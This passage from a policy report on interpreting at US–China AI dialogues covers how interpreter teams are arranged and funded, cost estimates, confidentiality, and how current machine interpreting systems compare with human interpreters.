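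A shared team avoids some of this, and both conveners can brief it. It seems best for most AI dialogues, if the conveners agree on the interpreters several weeks ahead. For a meeting about military AI, each side may still want at least one interpreter of its own.

If each side brings two interpreters, the sides also have to decide how to divide the work in the booth. Under the official model, the American pair would interpret only the American speakers. That keeps responsibility clear, but one pair could work through a 40-minute presentation while the other sat idle. All four could instead take turns regardless of who is speaking, which spreads the work more evenly but means that each side's speakers are sometimes interpreted by the other side's interpreters.

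None of the four arrangements is publicly documented for a US–China dialogue on AI, so one can only infer from how each series is organised. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams meet in neutral countries, so neither convener can simply lend staff from its own campus. They probably hire a team or bring people with them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have a single organiser, for whom hiring one team would be simplest. Either series may also do without interpreters because everyone speaks English.

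*Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) counts 22 meetings in the nuclear dialogue, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. A rule that the host supplies the interpreters would have suited this dialogue, because each side would have supplied them equally often. Whether the conveners had such a rule is not public.

Some dialogues have a convener on each side, so the two can easily share a team of interpreters. In October 2025 the China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held the eighth round of their talks, over four days in Beijing. Their agreed text, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), includes loss of control in what Americans mean by "AI security", although many English-speaking researchers would call it a safety problem. An interpreter hired by only one convener might learn that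 convener's usage and miss the other's, which is a good reason for both to brief the interpreter.

### Who funds the meetings

Interpreting normally comes out of the same budget as flights and hotels, so the funder of a dialogue usually pays for its interpreters indirectly. No separate interpreting budget appears to be public for any of the series discussed here.

The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, Andrew Forrest's Australian charity, have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Because the money is private and one funder is based outside both countries, neither government has an obvious hold over the interpreters. It remains unclear how the two conveners split the bills.

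The nuclear dialogue depended on one government for funding. Roberts estimates that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, spent about $5 million on it over 15 years. That is roughly $227,000 for each of the 22 meetings, though some of the money may have paid for reports and other work between meetings. Several American organisations took turns convening the dialogue, including the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the Naval Postgraduate School.

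Tsinghua University names the co-hosts of the 2026 London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but not a funder. The co-hosts may have relied on outside donors.

In 2019 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency stopped supporting the nuclear dialogue because Chinese participation had declined and China would not agree to official talks. This is the clearest case of a funder using its power, and it had nothing to do with interpreting. A funder that can end a series has little need to influence how interpreters translate terms such as "deterrence".

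### What three days of interpreting might cost

Interpreters' fees vary a great deal between cities and clients. The estimate below therefore uses round figures chosen for illustration, which a convener can replace with real quotes:

- Each interpreter charges $1,000 a day for three days of meetings and one day of preparation.
- Each needs a $1,500 flight and four nights at $300 for a hotel and meals.
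- A booth, headsets and a technician cost $3,000 a day.

One interpreter then costs $6,700, with $4,000 in fees and $2,700 in travel. At six hours a day, the meeting has 18 hours of sessions. If everything is interpreted consecutively and each interpretation takes as long as the original speech, the participants' own speech fills only nine of those hours.

| Arrangement | Interpreters | Equipment | Total | Cost per hour of original speech |
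|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, shared team of two | $13,400 | $9,000 | $22,400 | about $1,240 |
| Simultaneous, shared team of three | $20,100 | $9,000 | $29,100 | about $1,620 |
| Simultaneous, two from each side | $26,800 | $9,000 | $35,800 | about $1,990 |
| Consecutive, team of two | $13,400 | none | $13,400 | about $1,490 |

Three interpreters are safer than two for long technical days. Consecutive interpreting costs less than half as much as a simultaneous team of three, but the two cost about the same for a given amount of discussion.

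Consecutive interpreting becomes the more expensive option if the group wants the full 18 hours of discussion. The meeting would last six days, and the two interpreters would cost $21,200. The 24 participants would each need three more nights at $300 a night, adding $21,600. The total would be $42,800, but the hardest part would be persuading 24 busy people to stay another three days.

Higher fees would not change the comparison much. At $2,000 a day, the simultaneous team of three would cost $41,100 and the consecutive pair $21,400. Hiring locally would save $2,700 per interpreter, but a convener in a small city may struggle to find English–Chinese interpreters who can follow a discussion of machine learning. Translating twelve papers of 3,000 words each, at 15 cents a word, would add another $5,400.

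The nuclear dialogue's meetings cost an average of $227,000 each. A simultaneous team of three would cost about 13% of that, and a consecutive pair about 6%. The comparison is rough because those meetings took place between 2004 and 2019, but it suggests that a convener who can pay for the meeting can usually pay for good interpreters. Bringing two interpreters from each side costs $6,700 more than sharing a team of three, or $3,350 per side, so trust and confidentiality should matter more than money in that choice.

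### Does the paymaster affect the rendering?

The strongest reason to suspect that an interpreter's employer matters comes from the Chinese premier's press conferences, where a Foreign Ministry interpreter's changes to journalists' questions mostly favoured the government. But freelancers with no government to protect also softened a hostile speech. Neither study can separate the effect of an employer from an interpreter's own habits or national loyalty. Researchers could test this by having interpreters render the same recorded argument after telling a random half that the American side was paying and the rest that the Chinese side was. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment.

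Interpreters also may not share the sympathies of whoever pays them. Freeman recalled that one of his two American colleagues in 1972 was fiercely pro-Kuomintang, the party that governed Taiwan, and a close friend of Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader. The colleague went hunting with Chiang right after Nixon's visit. ADST records no mistranslation by this colleague, whose Chinese Freeman called excellent. But a Chinese official who knew of the friendship might well have preferred another interpreter, even though the United States was paying this one.

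Freelance interpreters have an incentive to please the conveners who might hire them again. Conveners want a friendly meeting that ends with a joint statement, so a freelancer may soften disagreements on both sides without favouring either country. A convener can reduce this temptation by instructing interpreters in writing to keep objections as strong as the speaker made them, even if the meeting goes badly.

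A second interpreter who listens for errors is a more reliable safeguard than an interpreter's good intentions. Official practice already provides one in consecutive interpreting. In simultaneous interpreting, the off-duty colleague needs to rest, so the conveners would have to hire an extra person, which would cost $6,700 under the assumptions above. This person could listen to both channels during the most important sessions and pass a note to the chair only when an error changes a commitment, a number or a negation, since correcting every clumsy phrase would halt the meeting.

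The two sides should agree on this role in advance. An American interpreter who interrupts a Chinese colleague may seem to be accusing that colleague of dishonesty. If the conveners have announced that either side may ask for a check, a correction is routine. Ji and Freeman's consultation is a good model because they dealt with the difficult points before the toast.

### Notes, recordings and confidentiality

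Interpreters hear everything, including remarks that participants would not want to see in a newspaper or an intelligence report. Members of AIIC already promise secrecy, but students and borrowed staff may not belong to any professional body, so the conveners should still put the confidentiality terms in a contract. The technician can also hear both channels and should sign the same terms.

The papers that interpreters receive beforehand are as sensitive as the discussion. A term list alone may reveal that a company is working on a particular weakness in its models. After the meeting, interpreters should return or delete confidential papers, delete any confidential material they have loaded into software, and keep only general vocabulary for future work.

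Even fragmentary notes from consecutive interpreting can show who raised which subject. The simplest rule is to collect and shred them at the end of each day, although they might help if the two sides later disagree about what someone promised. A better way to prevent such disputes is to write down any commitment in both languages before people leave the room, and keep that text.

Recordings would make errors easier to find, but many people speak less freely when recorded. For an ordinary closed dialogue, it seems better to record nothing and have the technician switch off any recording function. Conveners who want to study the quality of the interpreting could record a practice session with invented material.

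The conveners also need to agree on whether interpreters may write reports for whoever sent them. A government may expect a report from an interpreter it employs. Participants can accept this if they know about it, but if they discover it afterwards, the dialogue could end.

No contract can guarantee secrecy, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work and an American court can order a witness to testify. The participants are under the same laws as the interpreters, so changing interpreters does not remove the risk. Whoever interprets, participants should not bring up anything that would do serious damage if either government learned it.

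## Can machines do the interpreting?

Machines can now interpret a prepared English speech into Chinese about as well as many human interpreters. In the one published test that compared prepared and unscripted speech, they did much worse with an unscripted interview, which is closer to how people talk in a dialogue. That test used systems from February 2026, and the newer systems released since then may do better. Using machines in a closed meeting also raises the problem of where the audio is sent.

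### How machine interpreting works

Many systems use one program to turn speech into text, a second to translate the text, and sometimes a third to read the translation aloud. A word that the first program gets wrong usually stays wrong in the translation. Newer systems use a single model that translates directly from the sound.

In July 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a single-model system that can speak the translation in an imitation of the speaker's voice. ByteDance's own paper, *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (Cheng, Bao and colleagues, 2025), reports that the system cut the average delay of translations spoken this way from nearly ten seconds to three, and that human interpreters judged it more than 70% correct in complex situations.

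Every system needs a rule for when to start. If it starts too early, it may have to guess how the sentence ends, and if it waits, the listeners fall behind. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Babelfish*, explain how they taught a model this timing. They gave an existing model a finished translation together with longer and longer stretches of the recording, and noted how probable the model found each word. A word was ready once

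log p(word, given the speech so far) + 1 ≥ log p(word, given the whole recording)

With natural logarithms, this means the word has reached at least 37% of its final probability. One of their examples is 这使他清醒过来, roughly "this brought him to his senses". After 1.6 seconds of speech, the probability of *qingxing* (清醒, "clear-headed") was about 0.03%. After 1.92 seconds it was 58%, so *qingxing* could be output. The next word, *guolai* (过来), had passed the threshold earlier but could not be output before *qingxing*.

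Deng and colleagues used many such examples to train Babelfish, which translates between English and Chinese and shows the result as text. Every 0.32 seconds it either adds words or waits, and it never revises what it has already shown.

### Measuring quality and delay

Developers mostly use automatic scores to evaluate machine translation. BLEU counts how many short sequences of words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation, so it can give a good paraphrase a low score. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

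For delay, Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, compare the machine with an ideal interpreter who starts together with the speaker and spreads the words evenly over the sentence. If the machine says word i at time dᵢ and the ideal interpreter says it at dᵢ*, then for n words

average delay = (1/n) × Σ(dᵢ − dᵢ*)

For a six-second sentence with 12 words, the ideal interpreter says one word every half second. A machine that keeps this pace but starts three seconds late has a three-second delay.

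Xue and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found an average delay of 5.3 seconds when Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 interpreted five ten-minute technical talks from English into Chinese. The delay stayed stable because the spoken Chinese was shorter than the English. Japanese took longer to say than the English, and the system ended up more than 200 seconds behind. The study did not test Chinese into English. Spoken English may well be longer than the Chinese, so a convener should check whether the delay grows in that direction.

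Deng and colleagues compared Babelfish with five other systems in autumn 2026. The results below are for long recordings of spontaneous speech, ten in each direction:

| System | COMET, English to Chinese | COMET, Chinese to English | Delay in seconds (to Chinese / to English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babelfish | 82.8 | 77.8 | 1.7 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | 82.2 | 77.5 | 3.7 / 3.6 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 81.7 | 78.0 | 2.8 / 2.8 |
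| Hy-SimulMT | 79.4 | 75.1 | 2.7 / 1.9 |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 77.5 | 74.5 | 4.9 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 76.3 | 72.2 | 2.2 / 2.1 |

The delays are not fully comparable. Those for Babelfish and Hy-SimulMT leave out computing time, while the other four include the trip to a server and back.

It is unclear whether any newer system has overtaken ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0. Some appear to have caught up with it on COMET, but COMET is a weak guide to interpreting quality. In *EviSI*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional interpreters rate six commercial systems and checked whether automatic scores ranked them the same way. From the correlations they report, the 2022 version of COMET, which Deng and colleagues also used, ranked nine of the 15 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the interpreters did for interpreting into Chinese, and eight for interpreting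 into English. Random guessing would get seven or eight right on average. BLEU did better, with 12 and 11. By BLEU, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 came first on eight of Deng and colleagues' 11 test sets and Babelfish on only two. Human judges would have to rate the systems to establish which is better.

### Machines against 26 interpreters

The most useful test for US–China dialogues uses speeches about AI. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial products with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. The products were Doubao, iFlyrec, Youdao and the translation functions of Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting. Ding does not say which product got which result.

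One recording was a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The other was an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding and a second experienced interpreter marked each version for errors. A major error distorted or lost a key message, and five minor errors counted as one major error:

error score = major errors + minor errors / 5

| Recording | Best machine's error score | Human interpreters it beat |
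|---|---|---|
| Speech, first part | 7.0 | 22 of 26 |
| Speech, second part | 7.0 | 21 of 26 |
| Interview, first part | 14.4 | 3 of 26 |
| Interview, second part | 14.4 | 10 of 26 |

The choice of product matters a great deal, because the two weakest systems did worse than all 26 people on every part.

The machines and the people also made different kinds of mistakes. In the second part of the speech, the best machine skipped no minor details or list items, while the eight best interpreters skipped about ten each. But the machine made four major errors of meaning, compared with an average of 1.2 for those interpreters. In the first part of the interview, the three best machines averaged 11 major errors of meaning, while interpreters with total scores similar to theirs still averaged about six.

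An error of meaning is often worse than an omission, because the listener comes away with false information and no reason to doubt it. When Amodei mentioned "engineering leads" at Anthropic, one of the better systems misrecognized "leads" as "leaks" and produced a Chinese translation meaning that engineering information had leaked from the company, followed by a question about who did it. At a US–China meeting on AI, that mistake would give participants a false report of a security breach.

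Another error came from running two speakers together. Amodei thanked the interviewer for having him, and the interviewer replied, "Not at all." The system that did best on the speech translated the exchange as thanks for not making him attend in person. None of the five systems showed who was speaking. Four of them also mistook "march" in "that march has just been constant" for the month, which none of the interpreters did.

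The comparison has limits. It used only one speech and one interview, which differed in speed and number of speakers as well as preparation. The interpreters learned the topic only on arrival, so a well-briefed team should do better. Ding, one of the two judges, teaches interpreting, though the judges saw the machine versions mixed with transcripts of human ones, without names.

Korybski, Figiel and colleagues ran two machine services alongside professional and student interpreters at a live Polish–English event in Warsaw in 2025. According to Ding, the professionals did best and the machines worst. Yan and colleagues collected ratings of six systems. One system's average ranged from 62 to 86 depending on the recordings, but the six systems were never more than about ten points apart on the same recordings. A convener should therefore test a system on the kind of talk expected at the meeting.

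There seems to be no comparable test of current machines against interpreters on live discussion from Chinese into English, the direction most Americans would rely on. A study of 16 Chinese speeches at the UN General Assembly, described by Asia Research News, found that AI translations differed considerably from the UN interpreters' versions, even when the AI had extensive background information. This doesn't necessarily mean the AI translations were worse.

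### Accents, interruptions, terms and tone

Ding's test used two native speakers with standard accents. Many people at a US–China dialogue speak English as a second language, and some speak Chinese with a regional accent, so the machines would probably do worse there. Ding marked wrong numbers as a separate kind of minor error, but the main results do not show how common they were. In one example, one of the weaker systems changed a quantum computer's 200 seconds to 100 and translated its name, Sycamore, as a towering tree.

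People talking over each other is a more serious problem. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech recognition systems on recordings of conversations, mostly in Chinese and English. When other people talked over at least half of a remark, the systems made 27 to 39 more errors per 100 words than when nobody did. They also attributed more remarks to the wrong person. A chair can prevent much of this by letting only one person speak at a time. Giving each participant a separate microphone and audio channel should help too.

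The translation of technical terms is easier to improve. In *RASST*, Luo, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches a glossary during the speech and gives the translation model up to ten likely terms at a time. In the paper's example, a system without the glossary spelled out the name of the Japanese politician Shinzo Abe by sound, in a form Chinese readers would not recognise. Using the glossary raised the share of correctly translated terms by at least 10% in talks on language technology and by nearly 40% in lectures on cancer. The system still worked well with a glossary of 10,000 terms.

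A convener could load the meeting's term list into such a system. This would help with "reentry vehicle" but not with *anquan*, because a list that always translates it as "safety" is wrong whenever the speaker means "security".

Machines also lose much of the tone. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Ward, de Korte and colleagues asked four bilingual judges to rate how well short Spanish remarks kept their tone, feeling and intent in English. Versions re-enacted by the original speakers scored 4.59 out of 5, and the best machine scored 3.46. In a sample of 32 remarks, that machine conveyed 30 of the 107 things the speakers had expressed beyond the literal words, and it rarely conveyed hesitancy or amusement. The speakers could redo their English versions until they were satisfied, so a tired interpreter in a booth would score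 lower than they did. Still, a listener who hears only a flat machine voice may miss that a scientist is unsure of a result.

### Helping human interpreters

Software can also show the interpreter a live transcript, or just the numbers and terms as they come up. The machine in Ding's test was good at catching the details that interpreters tended to drop, such as the third item in a list. It seems sensible to let software catch these while a person works out the meaning.

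There is still little evidence that live transcripts help interpreters. Half of the human performances in Ding's test had a live transcript, and the best machine beat most interpreters on the prepared speech whether or not they had one. Tan, Orăsan and Braun (2025) tried out speech recognition with four trainees who interpreted between Chinese and English in scripted medical consultations. That is too few people to show what professionals would gain. A transcript can also distract. The UN interpreter whom Zhao and Pöchhacker studied left out more of the important information with a script than without one. A live transcript is worse than a script because it contains errors, so an interpreter who hears "leads" but reads "leaks" has to decide which is right.

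Interpreters can also use AI to prepare for a meeting. For a master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, *AI and corpora for interpreting*, Olivera (2026) built two Chinese–English glossaries for environmental diplomacy from the Chinese premier's press conferences. Olivera made one semi-automatically, with text-search software and online research, and the other with ChatGPT-5.5 Instant, to compare the two processes and the quality of the glossaries. Environmental diplomacy has produced decades of official documents, so the comparison can't show how well ChatGPT would handle newer AI terms. For an AI dialogue, a chatbot can turn 12 papers into a draft glossary within minutes, but it may give the standard translation of "loss of control" without mentioning that the two sides define it differently.

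### Where does the audio go?

Most of the systems in Deng and colleagues' comparison run on a company's servers. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 would send everything said in the room to ByteDance's cloud service, and GPT-Realtime-Translate would send it to an American one. The participants might be discussing weaknesses in the products of those companies or their competitors.

A contract can require the company to delete the audio, but neither delegation can easily check that it did. China's National Intelligence Law applies to companies as well as citizens, and American authorities can order a company to hand over data. In China, Deng and colleagues could reach the OpenAI and Google services only through proxies, which send the audio through another computer.

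| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Easy to set up | A company receives everything said |
| Open-weight model on an offline computer | The audio can stay in the room | Somebody has to install, test and secure it |
| No devices, human interpreters only | No machine hears the discussion | No live captions or software help |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Babelfish has about 30 billion parameters, which take up about 60 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. That is too much for most laptops but possible on a powerful workstation. *Hy-MT2* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes a smaller model for translating written text that needs only 440 megabytes of storage, though it would need separate speech recognition software to handle speech.

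Running the system offline protects the audio only if the computer actually has no network connection. The organisers should remove or disable its wireless hardware and wipe its storage afterwards. They should also ask about personal devices. ByteDance announced in *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released* (2025) that it would build the system into its earbuds, so a participant wearing them to follow the discussion could unintentionally send the whole meeting to a server.

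Either side might distrust a model developed in the other's country. An offline model cannot send data to its developer, but it could still slant its translations on some subjects, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting its 30 billion parameters. Both open models in the comparison come from Chinese developers, so the Americans would have more reason to worry. The two sides could test the model together beforehand on sentences that each chooses, including criticism of both governments. Each side could also read captions from its own offline system. If the two versions differ on an important point, the chair can ask the speaker what they meant.

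Captions may also make people more guarded, as a recording does, because they are a written record of who said what. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but the possibility is a good reason to show only the last few lines, leave out names and save nothing. Voice imitation is best switched off, because a mistranslation is harder to disown when it comes in the speaker's own voice, and because the system must first process a sample of that voice.

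### Replace interpreters or assist them?

The case for machine interpreting is strongest where there would otherwise be no interpreting. A machine doesn't get tired, and copies of it can serve several working groups at once. It would probably cost far less than the $29,100 estimated for a team of three interpreters. If it runs offline, fewer people also hear confidential discussions. A small convener who could otherwise invite only fluent English speakers might reasonably use a machine for prepared talks and hand out the written text as a check.

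The case for keeping human interpreters is stronger for live argument. Eleven major errors of meaning in 15 minutes or less would be too many for a group trying to decide what counts as a serious incident. Human interpreters make such errors too, but they can ask what a speaker meant and adapt to the situation. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, describes speech translation systems as accurate but "rather static" by comparison. This may change quickly as models improve.

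Interpreters tend to prefer machines that assist them to machines that replace them. They have a financial interest in this view, and the companies that publish test results for their own systems have the opposite interest. A professional talk at the University of Leeds covered the technology's benefits, the risks of breaching confidentiality and of losing skills through over-reliance, and the need for interpreters to explain their value to clients. One interpreter told The Brussels Times that listeners lose emotion and idiom when they hear a machine, and that the market is shrinking so much that people in their twenties shouldn't train for the job.

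For now, the most sensible choice for a well-funded dialogue is to use human interpreters for the discussion, with an offline system that shows them numbers and terms if both sides agree to it. At meals and on excursions, where nobody is making commitments, an offline device could help people who would otherwise sit in silence. The conveners should repeat their tests before every meeting, because a system that fails once may be good enough a few months later. A fair test would use 20 minutes of unscripted argument about an invented subject, in both languages and with the participants' own accents. Bilingual experts from both sides would then count the errors that change a claim.
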